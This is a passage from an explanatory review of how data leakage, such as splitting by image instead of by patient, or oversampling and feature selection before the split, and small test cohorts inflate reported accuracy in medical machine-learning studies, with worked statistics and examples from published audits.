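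A small gain is expected here because a test eye can have at most one other eye from the same patient in the training set, and the two eyes often have different labels. On average across seven disease categories, 44% of patients with a disease had it in only one eye. In this collection, the labels affected AUC more than the split did, as giving both eyes the patient's overall diagnosis lowered it by 0.027.

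Reported performance rises more when blood cells from the same person appear in both the training and test sets. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) used a public leukaemia collection of 10,661 single-cell images from 73 people, about 146 each. It trained two standard classifiers on features from a fixed, pretrained network. Splitting the cells at random rather than by person raised the AUC from 0.880 to 0.920 for one classifier and from 0.878 to 0.916 for the other. Albzour expects a larger effect in networks that adjust all their layers to the data, but did not test this.

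The same two classifiers reached 0.744 and 0.781 on another 28 people from the same challenge. Splitting by patient had removed one cause of inflated scores, but the earlier scores still overestimated performance on these new patients. Albzour also compared earlier papers on this collection. Those that split by image reported accuracies of up to 97.9%, while two that used the challenge's official test set reported F1 scores of about 0.88 and 0.90.

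Rahman and Bagci (2026), in *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification*, used 5,300 X-rays of single teeth from 3,243 patients. They kept each patient's images together in every split and did not measure how much a tooth-level split would have raised the scores. The increase would probably have been small, because their best network already had an average F1 score of 0.979 across the four classes, and 1,293 patients had teeth in more than one class. For these patients, who account for at least 2,586 of the images, recognising the patient is not enough to diagnose the tooth.

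### Windows of brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers usually cut each recording into short windows, which turns about a hundred people into many thousands of examples. In *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, Aggul (2026) did this with two public datasets, one of 121 children with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and one of 149 adults with and without Parkinson's disease. The windows lasted two seconds and overlapped by half, so neighbouring windows shared one second of signal.

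Balanced accuracy fell from 95.6% to 61.0% for ADHD and from 92.0% to 56.2% for Parkinson's when the data were split by participant instead of by shuffled windows. These figures imply an *r* of 0.8 to 0.9, close to the value for the brain scans. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so the problem is not limited to deep networks.

*Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* describes the same comparison with a deep network on three datasets. Shuffling added 28.3, 12.8 and 4.0 points. The smallest gain, which was not statistically significant, came from a dataset where the network already scored 81% on new people.

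*The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), which compared over 100,000 trained models, supports splitting EEG data by person except for brain-computer interfaces, which let a user control a device with brain signals. For these, it accepts training and testing on the same person. A maker can calibrate such a device on its future user, but a diagnostic test has to work on new patients.

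*Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, a review of AI methods for detecting signs of epilepsy in routine EEG recordings, found that only eight studies (22%) reported keeping each patient's samples on one side of the train-test split.

Official splits of EEG datasets can also put the same patient in both the training and test sets. The owners of CAUEEG, a public dataset, supply a file that removes this overlap by dropping 65 of the 237 test recordings. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compares a simple classifier with a large pretrained model on this dataset. The simple classifier's lead was about five points larger on the full test set than on the recordings without overlap, so patient overlap may also favour one method over another.

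### Test patients in a large model's training data

Many teams now start from a large model that someone else has trained. If that model was trained on data from the test patients, carefully splitting the team's own data does not prevent the overlap. The risk is high in pathology because most public slides with written reports come from one archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which developers use both to train models that answer questions about slides and to build tests for those models.

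Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, compared the TCGA patient codes in training collections with those in tests. One training collection, WSI-Bench, contained 92.3% of the patients in one widely used test, 100% of those in another, and 83.1% of those in its own test set. Published papers had described results on such tests as "zero-shot", meaning that the model had no training on the task.

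One study measured the effect of this overlap by running a published model, WSI-LLaVA, on one test and comparing its results for patients in its training data with those for patients who were not.

| Questions | Patients in training data | Patients not in training data | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About microscopy | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 |
| About one type of cancer (UCEC) | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 |
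| About two types (UCEC and COAD) | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 |
| About diagnosis | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 |

Zhang and colleagues treat the agreement between the four rows as the reliable finding, but the rows are not independent, since the third includes the second. The groups of unseen patients are also tiny. One more correct answer out of 14 would have nearly closed the microscopy gap. The audit gives strong evidence that the same patients appear in both the training and test sets, but only weak evidence of how much this raises the reported accuracy.

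Comparing models does not settle whether patient overlap raises scores on this test. The model with the highest score, 89.6%, had 92.3% overlap. But PathGen-LLaVA had 94.3% overlap and scored 46.5%, while SlideChat had no detectable overlap and scored 81.2%.

The audit covers only the stage in which a model learns from questions and answers. Before that, an image encoder trains on huge numbers of slides to turn each one into a list of numbers, and developers rarely publish which slides they used. Zhang and colleagues could not measure overlap at this earlier stage, but they found that the encoders' output can identify patients. A simple classifier picked the right patient for 14% of slides with one encoder and 20% with another, 45 and 65 times the rate expected by chance.

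Overlap does not always help a model. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 23.3% of the questions in one radiology test used images that closely resembled figures in published articles. The models assigned no higher probability to the correct answers for these questions than for the others. The matches were probably similar views of different patients.

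An advantage of private data is that scans that never left the hospital cannot be in a public training collection. But the test patients' scans will still be in the training data if the hospital pretrains a model on its whole archive before choosing those patients, and outsiders cannot check whether it did.

### Spotting an image-level split in a paper

A paper that gives the size of its training and test sets only in images, without the number of patients in each, leaves out the most important detail. Exact proportions can also suggest that the images were split without regard to patient. The patient-level folds of Li and Oluwadare held 542, 679, 572, 628 and 643 slices because patients contribute unequal numbers, whereas shuffled slices would normally give five folds of about 613. Exact proportions are not proof, though, because the third version of the large retinal set has a test set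 of exactly 1,000 images that shares no patients with the training set.

High accuracy on a difficult task is also a warning sign of patient overlap. According to *More slices, less truth*, papers that choose test images at random usually report more than 95%, while papers that test on separate patients report 60% to 90%. But some tasks are easy, and the tooth classifier reached 0.979 with different patients in the training and test sets.

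*BrainFusionNet* reports a cross-validation accuracy of 98.92% ± 0.17 on a public brain tumour collection that has no patient identifiers. To prevent leakage, the team altered and blended images only after the split, and the paper cites the similar scores across folds as evidence of stability. Neither of these common reassurances rules out shared patients. If every fold has the same leak, the scores will be high and similar in all of them.

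A team that holds the data can test for the fault by giving each patient a random diagnosis, training again and scoring the network against those same random labels. A score well above chance means the network is recognising patients. Tampu and colleagues trained on random labels but scored against the real ones, so a network that recognised a patient would have repeated a random label, which does not help it match the real one. Their result was inconclusive (p = 0.071) even for the split with 92% overlap.

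Released code can show whether the program shuffled patients or images when splitting the data, as it did for Hon and Khan. Without the code, the data or a list of which images went into each set, readers must rely on the team's description of the split, which is sometimes missing. Tampu and colleagues found two OCT papers on private data that reported 98% sensitivity and 99.2% accuracy without describing the split.

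A team that reports splitting its images by patient may still have accidentally put the same person in both the training and test sets, for example because the hospital gave that person a new number on a second visit. A published list of images with a code for each patient would let outsiders confirm that no code appears in both sets, but only the hospital can confirm that each code stands for a different person.

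## Preprocessing fitted before the data are split

Even if each patient's images stay on one side of the split, information from test patients can leak into training when the team preprocesses all the data before splitting it. Some preprocessing steps depend on the data as a whole, such as calculating an average brightness or selecting the most informative measurements, and others copy data. A team should run both kinds on the training set alone. Steps that apply a fixed rule to each image, such as shrinking it to a set size, can run at any time.

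The correct order is:

1. Divide the patients into training and test sets.
2. Work out every data-dependent setting, such as an average or a list of useful features, from the training set.
3. Copy or alter images in the training set only.
4. Train the network.
5. Apply the settings from step 2, unchanged, to the test set and measure the score.

The faulty order is:

1. Work out the settings from all the patients.
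2. Copy or alter images from all the patients.
3. Divide the resulting images into training and test sets.
4. Train the network and measure the score.

In cross-validation, the team has to repeat steps 2 to 5 of the correct order from scratch for every fold.

### Copying the ill patients

Ill patients are often a small minority of a cohort, and a network trained on such data may learn to classify everyone as healthy. Oversampling, a common remedy, repeats the ill patients' images until the two groups are the same size.

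Suppose a cohort has 90 healthy patients and 10 ill ones, with one image each. The team copies each ill patient's image until there are nine of it, then randomly assigns 80% of the resulting 180 images to the training set. If an ill patient's image appears in the test set, the chance that the other eight copies are all there too is less than 0.2⁸, or about 3 in a million. The network has therefore almost certainly trained on every ill patient's image in the test set.

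A network that only memorised its training images and labelled all other images healthy would get a balanced accuracy of 100% on this test. If the team had split the patients first, the test set would have held about 2 ill and 18 healthy patients. The same network would have labelled them all healthy and got a balanced accuracy of 50%.

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, creates new cases instead of exact duplicates, so removing exact duplicates would not catch any of them. It represents each patient as a list of numbers, picks an ill patient and one of the most similar other ill patients, and generates a case somewhere on the line between them. Going from 10 ill cases to 90 requires 80 synthetic cases, each built from two patients, so each original ill patient contributes to 16 on average. If the team splits the data afterwards, the training set will contain many cases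 built partly from test patients, and most of the ill cases in the test set will be synthetic.

Augmentation, which adds rotated, flipped or brightened versions of each image, causes the same problem when it comes before the split. If every scan has four altered versions and 20% of the images go into the test set at random, the chance that a test image has no other version of itself in training is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This affects healthy patients as well as ill ones. A network is also good at matching the versions, because augmentation is meant to teach it that a rotated scan has the same label as the original. Deep learning software can usually avoid the problem by repeating and altering images during training instead, when only training images are used.

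### Near-perfect predictions of preterm birth

Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, traced near-perfect results in studies predicting preterm birth (before 37 weeks) to oversampling before the split. The studies made their predictions from the electrical activity of the womb's muscle, and all used the same public collection of 300 recordings, each from a different pregnancy. Of those pregnancies, 38 ended early and 262 at term. Of the 24 machine learning studies that had used the collection by January 2020, 11 appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data.

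Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all 11 studies, making the most favourable choice wherever a paper omitted a detail. They could get close to the published figures only by oversampling before the split. Seven of the studies had reported an AUC.

| Year of study | Published AUC | Rebuilt, oversampled before the split | Rebuilt, oversampled after the split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
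| 2013 | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 | 0.495 |
| 2015 | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 | 0.464 |
| 2015 | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 | 0.438 |
| 2016 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 | 0.508 |
| 2016 | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 | 0.491 |
| 2018 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 | 0.575 |
| 2020 | 0.888 | 0.917 | 0.519 | 0.484 |

Oversampling before splitting the data, rather than after, raised AUC by 0.36 to 0.49, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1. The other four studies had reported accuracies of 83% to 97%, but their methods reached AUCs of only 0.47 to 0.57 when the data were split first. Even with the best of 19 oversampling methods, none of the 11 studies' methods exceeded an AUC of 0.65.

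Vandewiele and colleagues also ran SMOTE on 10,000 random points, a tenth of them labelled positive at random. The AUC was 0.48 when they split the points before oversampling and 0.95 when they split them afterwards. Balancing such a set takes about 8,000 synthetic points, so with the later split roughly eight in nine positive test points are synthetic. These lie close to training points generated from the same originals, and a model can recognise the resulting clusters even though the original labels are random.

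Rebuilding 11 studies took a great deal of work, including programming more than fifty features. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes a check that takes much less work. It tests whether any evaluation on the stated patients could have produced the published scores. With 38 preterm recordings, for example, a sensitivity calculated over the whole set can be 36/38 = 94.7% or 37/38 = 97.4%, but not 96%. An impossible score suggests that the team tested on something other than the 38 real recordings, such as an oversampled set. The check needs only the published scores and the number of cases, so it also works for private data. However, it can miss a faulty study whose scores happen to be possible.

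### How much oversampling adds in radiomics

The preterm studies all used one dataset, on which models scored close to chance when this error was avoided. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured the effect of the same error on 15 public datasets of measurements that software had taken from scans. The datasets had 51 to 922 patients, mostly with cancer. Demircioğlu trained models with resampling done inside each fold and with resampling done before the data were split, then compared the best model from each approach.

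Oversampling before splitting the data raised the AUC by up to 0.34. The gain grew by about 0.10 with each step in the ratio between the classes, for example from 1:1 to 2:1, because a greater imbalance requires more artificial cases. Undersampling, which discards patients from the larger group instead of adding cases to the smaller one, raised the AUC by at most 0.04 when done before the split.

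To see how common the error is, Demircioğlu searched for 2023 radiomics papers that mentioned resampling and found 34. Five had probably resampled before the split, and a sixth was too vague to judge. Only one of these six shared its data, and that file lacked the outcomes the model was meant to predict, so nobody outside the teams could rerun any of the six.

One team reported an AUC of 0.85 for finding bone metastases on CT that radiologists cannot see, and described oversampling the data before splitting them. Demircioğlu estimated the true AUC at 0.65 to 0.70, but this is an extrapolation from other datasets. A second study, which predicted lung metastases in thyroid cancer, comes closer to a controlled comparison. Only 212 of its 9,738 patients had lung metastases, and it resampled the data in two ways before training. Oversampling gave an AUC of 0.99 and undersampling gave 0.85.

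Vandewiele and colleagues measured a benefit of 3 to 10% from oversampling in the correct order, but Demircioğlu misreads this as a finding that the bias was only 3 to 10%.

### Choosing features with the test patients included

Radiomics software can produce thousands of measurements, or features, per patient, and teams usually keep the few that best separate ill patients from healthy ones. If teams choose the model's features before splitting the data, the test patients' data influence the choice.

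A simulation in Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* shows how much selecting features before the split can lower the estimated error. It has 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 features of pure noise, so every model has a true error rate of 50%. Selecting the 100 features most correlated with the class across all 50 samples, and then cross-validating a simple classifier on them, gives an average estimated error of 3%.

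The reason is the number of features. In 50 samples, a noise feature's correlation with the class is typically about 0.14 in size, but the top 100 of 5,000 such features will all exceed about 0.33. Selection keeps the features whose chance patterns fit all 50 samples, including those later used for testing. These patterns would not hold in new samples.

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with 200 samples and 10,000 noise features. Selecting the best 25 features before the split produced a test accuracy of 76%.

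Real features contain some signal, which leaves less room for a false gain. Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, fitted over 50,000 models to ten public radiomics datasets. Selecting features before cross-validation raised the best AUC on every dataset, by 0.02 to 0.15.

| Dataset | Patients | Features | AUC, features chosen within each fold | AUC, features chosen first |
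|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, MRI (2019) | 100 | 7,105 | 0.854 | 1.000 |
| Lung cancer, CT (2018) | 183 | 1,004 | 0.621 | 0.770 |
| Thyroid cancer, ultrasound (2020) | 768 | 940 | 0.631 | 0.698 |
| Prostate cancer, MRI (2020) | 260 | 264 | 0.965 | 0.985 |

The gain tended to be larger for datasets with more features per patient, as the noise simulation suggests. The perfect score in the first row is an artefact, and the team that released those data had reported 0.88.

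As with shared patients, the error inflates the score most where the model is weakest. Becker, Neidert and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction*, extracted 1,284 features from the scans of 60 people with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. For death within a year, the AUC was 0.593 when they chose the features after splitting the data and 0.223 higher when they chose them before. For death within six months, it was 0.815 with the correct order and 0.073 higher with the faulty one. With 60 patients, both gains are rough estimates, but the faulty order scored higher in 14 of the 15 test folds for the first task and 12 of 15 for the second.

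Deep networks learn their own features from images, so a study that trains one from start to finish has no separate feature-selection step. Many medical studies, however, use a pretrained network to turn each scan into a long list of numbers and then keep the most useful ones. If they make that selection before splitting the data, information from the test set can leak into training.

### Why scaling does so little harm

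Scaling data with the average and standard deviation of the whole dataset is a common textbook example of leakage, but it has little effect. With 800 training and 200 test patients, including the test patients typically shifts the average by about 1.6% of a standard deviation, and this shifts every patient's value by the same amount. The scaling also doesn't use the diagnoses.

Demircioğlu (2024), in *The effect of feature normalization methods in radiomics*, tested feature scaling on 15 public radiomics datasets. Scaling all the data before cross-validation usually changed the AUC by about 0.001 on average. The largest change on any dataset was 0.022, with one unusual scaling formula.

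Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared several errors on 2,047 general-purpose datasets of numerical tables, not images. On a subset, Roth also reduced the number of rows to see how this affected the gain in AUC.

| Rows used | Gain from scaling first | Gain from oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.247 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.177 |
| 500 | 0.000 | 0.109 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.069 |

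The scaling column is more reliable than the last column, which covers oversampling. Roth says in one place that the oversampling was done before the split and in another that it was confined to one side of the split, so it is unclear exactly which error the last column measures. Selecting features before the split added 0.018 on average where there was more than one feature for every ten rows, and almost nothing elsewhere. The effect is larger in radiomics, where features often outnumber patients.

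Preprocessing fitted before the split inflates accuracy more when it uses the labels. Roth tested two ways of turning categories, such as hospital wards, into numbers, fitting both on the whole dataset. Giving each category an arbitrary code added 0.0006 to the AUC. Replacing each category with its share of positive cases added 0.021, because that share includes the test patients' own outcomes.

Scanner harmonisation adjusts measurements so that those from different machines match. Some methods need the diagnoses because they preserve the difference between ill and healthy patients while removing the difference between scanners. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, a 2026 review, lists harmonisation among the steps that inflate scores when teams run them before the split.

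Scaling images with an average from the whole dataset gives readers little reason to discard a result, but oversampling before the split is a good reason to ignore the score until someone repeats the test.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's count

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in their own fields. Their 2022 preprint lists 20 reviews from 17 fields, which together found errors in 329 papers. The published version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), puts the number of papers at 294. By May 2024, their online list had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

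They call the count a lower bound, and it cannot be used to estimate how common leakage is, because it covers only fields where someone has looked for it. Findings vary widely among the medical reviews on the list. One found problems in 39 of 50 radiology papers, another in 48 of 71 clinical epidemiology papers, and a third in 3 of 15 medical papers.

Their taxonomy has eight types of leakage in three groups, which DataEval's *Data Leakage* sets out in full.

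| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Training and test data not kept apart | No test set; preprocessing on both together; feature selection on both together; duplicates in both |
| Features the model should not have | Stand-ins for the outcome, or information that would not exist yet |
| Test data unlike the population of interest | Test data older than the training data; shared patients or other dependence; an unrepresentative sample |

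The taxonomy sorts errors by where they happen, not by how much they affect the score. "Preprocessing on both together" covers scaling, which adds about 0.001 to the AUC, and oversampling, which can add 0.3. Two papers listed under the same entry may therefore have very different scores after correction.

### Finding the error in code

Software can look for these errors without any patient data, because a program's code usually shows the order of its steps. Yang and colleagues wrote a tool that follows each dataset through a program and notes which operations combine information from several rows, which ones duplicate rows, and where the split happens. Its results matched human judgement 92.9% of the time. It found leakage in nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks (documents that mix code with its results). That figure does not apply directly to medical papers, because many of the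 notebooks were tutorials or competition entries and the count includes repeated use of the same test set. The tool also cannot detect that two rows belong to the same patient, because that depends on what the data mean.

*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built this analysis into a popular code editor and added automatic repairs, such as moving the split above the preprocessing. Users still need to check the repairs. The repaired example printed in the paper would not run, because it splits a variable before the program creates it. When a team has used a test set too often, the repair inserts a command to load a new one, but a hospital with 200 patients may not have another test set.

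Newer tools use language models, which can handle a wider range of programs. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) uses a small model to answer 66 fixed questions about each file. On hand-labelled notebooks, it found every case of preprocessing leakage, but about a third of its warnings were false. It did not detect overlap leakage, which in Yang and colleagues' classification includes oversampling before the split, so it missed the more harmful error. On code from 38 published scientific papers, a larger model classed only 5 of its 21 most serious warnings as correct.

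False alarms are also a problem for stronger models. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models caught almost all the flaws planted in statistical programs but also flagged 17 to 50% of the correct programs. If 15% of studies contained a flaw, as in Demircioğlu's sample of 34 papers, and a model caught them all, between half and three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. A person would have to check each warning, which is feasible for a journal reviewing one submission but slow for a whole literature.

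The same paper cites evidence that a language model finds such pitfalls far better when it has a study's code and logs than when it has only the written paper. A hospital could therefore let outsiders check for these errors by releasing its code while keeping the scans private. The release has to include the image preparation code, because a team may have copied images in a separate script before splitting the data. The training code would then show a correct split, even though the folder being split already contained the copies.

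## How small cohorts produce high scores

Even when a team keeps its training and test patients strictly apart, a small test set can lead it to publish a score well above what its network will achieve on new patients. Chance moves the score on a small test set several points up or down, and teams are more likely to publish a score that chance has raised.

### The margin of error around 38 out of 40

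Suppose a network classifies 38 of 40 test patients correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Another 40 patients from the same hospital would probably give a different score. A 95% confidence interval is a range of accuracies that reflects this uncertainty. If the team repeated the test on many new groups of 40 and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the network's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over all patients of this kind.

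For accuracy, sensitivity and other simple proportions, the Wilson interval works well even in small samples. Its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the measured proportion, *n* is the number of patients and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 40, this comes to (0.998 ± 0.083) / 1.096, or 83.5% to 98.6%. The network might misclassify one patient in 70 or one in six.

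A simpler formula, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 88.2% to 101.8% for the same result, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For a network that classified all 40 patients correctly, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 91.2% to 100%.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested formulas for confidence intervals on the results of 19 models on each of 24 imaging tasks. They treated a smoothed version of each model's results as the truth, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it and counted how often the interval contained the true score. With ten test cases, Wilson intervals for accuracy contained it close to 95% of the time. Intervals from two versions of the bootstrap, a method that resamples the test cases, contained it 91% and 88% of the time. Above about 25 cases, the choice of method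 made little difference. Even a reliable interval can be nearly useless in a small cohort, since the typical interval with ten cases was about 50 points wide.

AUC needs its own formula, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. It gives the standard error, the typical distance between a measured value and the true one:

√((*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)) / (*n*₁ × *n*₀))

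*A* is the AUC, *n*₁ is the number of ill patients and *n*₀ is the number of healthy ones. *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the chance that two random ill patients both score above a random healthy one, and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) approximates the chance that a random ill patient scores above two random healthy ones. For an AUC of 0.90 with 25 patients in each group, the numerator is 0.09 + 24 × 0.0082 + 24 × 0.0426 = 1.31. Dividing by 625 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.046, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.99.

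The size of the smaller group affects the standard error more than the total number of patients does. With 10 ill and 240 healthy patients, the standard error is 0.066, which is higher than with 25 of each, although the cohort is five times as large.

### The best of twenty pipelines

These intervals describe one network tested once, but most teams try many designs, settings and preprocessing pipelines. Suppose a team tests 20 pipelines on the same 50 patients, and each pipeline has a true accuracy of 80%. Any one pipeline has a 5% chance of scoring 90% or more. If their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 scores that high, and the best score averages about 90%. A team that reports its best score therefore overstates the accuracy by about ten points on average, even if it ran every test correctly.

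| Test patients | Average best score of 20 pipelines that are each 80% accurate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 500 | 83% |

Real pipelines tend to fail on the same difficult patients, so the best score rises less than it would if their errors were independent. If the scores of any two pipelines had a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 would average about 87% on 50 patients. With a correlation of 0.8, it would average about 85%.

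Varoquaux and Cheplygina looked for this effect in eight medical imaging competitions on Kaggle, which scores entries on a public test set during the competition and on a private one at the end. They treated the typical difference between scores on the two test sets as noise and compared it with the winner's lead over an entry at the top-10% mark. The noise was larger than the lead in five competitions. In a sixth, on outlining pneumothoraces, scores dropped on the private set by more than the winner's lead, a sign that teams had tuned their entries to the public set. The lead was larger than the noise in only two competitions. Published studies seldom have a private test set that could reveal the problem.

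Publication adds another round of selection. Suppose many teams test a method with a true accuracy of 75% on 40 patients each, and only those that measure 80% or more write a paper. About 30% of the teams will reach that threshold by luck, and their papers will report an average of 83%. A team with 400 patients has only about a 1% chance of measuring 80% or more. It will probably measure something close to 75% and, after years of collecting data, publish it anyway. The published small studies will then report higher accuracy than the large ones, although all of them tested the same method.

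### Reported accuracy falls as cohorts grow

Varoquaux and Cheplygina found this pattern in research on Alzheimer's disease in 2022, when they combined six reviews of machine learning on brain scans that covered more than 500 publications. Cohorts had grown over the years, the largest to more than a thousand people, but diagnosis had not become more accurate. Studies with more people tended to report lower accuracy. The lack of progress was clearest in predicting whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will get worse, the question that matters most to doctors. Among the large studies, later ones did better than earlier ones, so methods had improved.

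Apart from chance and selection, small studies may score higher because their task is easier. They often recruit from one clinic with one scanner and may include only clear-cut cases. Leakage is another possible explanation, since it inflates scores most when there are few patients and many features, as in the radiomics datasets.

Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, removed these other explanations by drawing small samples from a single large group. Their data came from a 2018 competition in which 49 teams used brain MRI to try to distinguish people with depression from healthy people. The teams reached accuracies of 60% to 65%, although many smaller studies had reported 80% or more. *From multivariate methods to an AI ecosystem* reports similarly low accuracy, 50% to 60%, in more than 3,400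 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

Flint and colleagues used 1,868 people from the competition, half of them with depression. A standard classifier (not a deep network) was 61% accurate on the full data. They simulated small studies by drawing 1,000 random samples of each size from 4 to 150 people. In one experiment they shrank the whole study and used leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each person with a model trained on all the others. In a second they shrank only the training set, and in a third only the test set.

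| What they shrank | Range of accuracy with 20 people | Range with 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 10% to 95% | 35% to 81% |
| The training set, with 300 test people | 32% to 69% | 51% to 70% |
| The test set, with one fixed model | 35% to 95% | 51% to 79% |

Small training sets sometimes produced poor models, and no model trained on 20 people scored above 69%. Small test sets, however, made the same model look excellent or useless. It scored 70% or more on 30% of the 20-person test sets and 13% of the 100-person ones. If its true accuracy were 61%, it would score that high on 100 people by chance only about 4% of the time. Its scores centred on 65%, so the 300 people in the test pool were probably slightly easier to classify than average.

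Misleading scores in this experiment were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the scores of a dummy classifier that ignored the scans varied just as widely. Flint and colleagues point out that low scores are much less likely to be published, so published scores would skew high even though the error is symmetrical. Their finding that small training sets do little harm may not apply to deep networks, because their simple classifier stopped improving at about 30 people in the training set.

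In *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021) plotted the reported accuracy of 51 classifiers that detect cognitive impairment from speech against the number of people in each study. Larger studies tended to report lower accuracy, both for Alzheimer's disease and for milder or other impairments. The paper also cites two analyses that found the same trend, one of more than 200 brain imaging studies and one of 55 autism studies.

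Their explanation is that speech software turns each recording into hundreds or thousands of measurements, while a study may have only tens of speakers. Most possible combinations of measurements therefore don't occur in any speaker in the study, so two classifiers that agree on all of those speakers can disagree about a new one. This explains why scores from small studies are unreliable, but selection is still needed to explain why the published scores are high.

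Meta-analyses can add another round of selection. *The diagnostic performance of machine learning based on resting-state functional magnetic resonance*, a meta-analysis on depression, kept only the best result when a paper had tested several models on the same data. It also suggests that there is publication bias, because the papers it covers did not present negative results.

### Why patients are the unit

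In all these formulas, *n* is the number of independent results. Twenty slices from one patient share the same anatomy, scanner and disease, so a network that gets one right will probably get most of the others right. Counting slices, tiles or pixels as if they were patients makes the interval far too narrow.

A rough correction is the effective sample size, which weights each patient by how much they contribute to the score:

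(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose a test set has 400 slices from ten patients, with 100 slices from each of two patients and 25 from each of the other eight. Weighting patients by their slice counts gives an effective size of 400² / (2 × 100² + 8 × 25²) = 6.4 patients. If the network classifies 95% of the slices correctly, the Wilson interval is 92% to 97% with *n* = 400 and 57% to nearly 100% with *n* = 6.4. The rebuilt pathology benchmark described earlier had the same problem, with an effective size of about six slides out of 24.

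This correction treats all of a patient's slices as one result. If the results for a patient's slices agree only partly, the test set holds somewhat more information. For ten patients with 40 slices each and a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same patient, the 400 slices give as much information as 400 / (1 + 39 × 0.5), or about 20, independent slices.

Calle, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of nested cross-validation, automated hyperparameter optimization, high-performance computing*, trained networks to recognise three kinds of kidney tissue in 18,000 OCT images from only ten kidneys. When they held out one kidney at a time, accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.96, with an average of 0.84 and a standard error of 0.03. Treating the 18,000 images as independent would give a standard error of 0.003, which is ten times too small.

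Weighting can also change which model appears best. Borst, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *MedSegBenchmarker*, compared eleven segmentation networks on three datasets at two image sizes. They calculated the Dice coefficient from the same predictions by pooling the pixels of all images, by averaging over images and by averaging over classes. Pooling gives large structures more weight. The choice of method changed the top-ranked network in three of the six settings.

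### Training the same network again

Selection can also happen between runs of a single method, because each new random seed produces a different network.

In the retraining experiment of Bosma and colleagues, 15% of the comparisons came out as significant instead of 5%, because the usual test, paired bootstrapping, accounts for luck in the choice of test patients but not for luck in training. The test repeatedly resamples the patients and counts how often one network beats the other. One of two networks trained with the same method may really be slightly better, so the test can correctly detect a difference between them even when a paper's claim about the method is wrong. At the stricter threshold of 0.001, where chance alone should produce one significant result in 1,000 comparisons, 3 of the 174 were significant.

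Bosma and colleagues propose training each of two methods several times and comparing their scores with a permutation test, which shuffles the scores between the methods to see how often chance produces as large a gap. In 30,000 simulated comparisons of identical methods, this gave a false positive 4.7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The drawback is that each method may need five to ten training runs. They also estimated that the leader of a prostate cancer competition would have only a 38% chance of coming first again if every team retrained its method.

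Small training sets may make this worse. In the retraining experiment, the gap between the best and worst run was widest for pancreatic cancer (242 training scans), narrower for prostate cancer (3,050) and narrowest for lung nodules (5,282). This order is what one would expect, but it is weak evidence because there are only three tasks and they also differ in other ways.

In *Reducing Variability of Multiple Instance Learning Methods for Digital Pathology*, Mammadov, Le Folgoc and colleagues (2025) found that scores varied much more in networks that diagnose whole tissue slides from thousands of small patches. They trained five published methods ten times each, changing only the random seeds. The table gives AUC out of 100 on Camelyon16, a public collection of about 400 slides for finding breast cancer that has spread.

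| Method | Worst run | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 85.7 | 90.3 | 92.6 |
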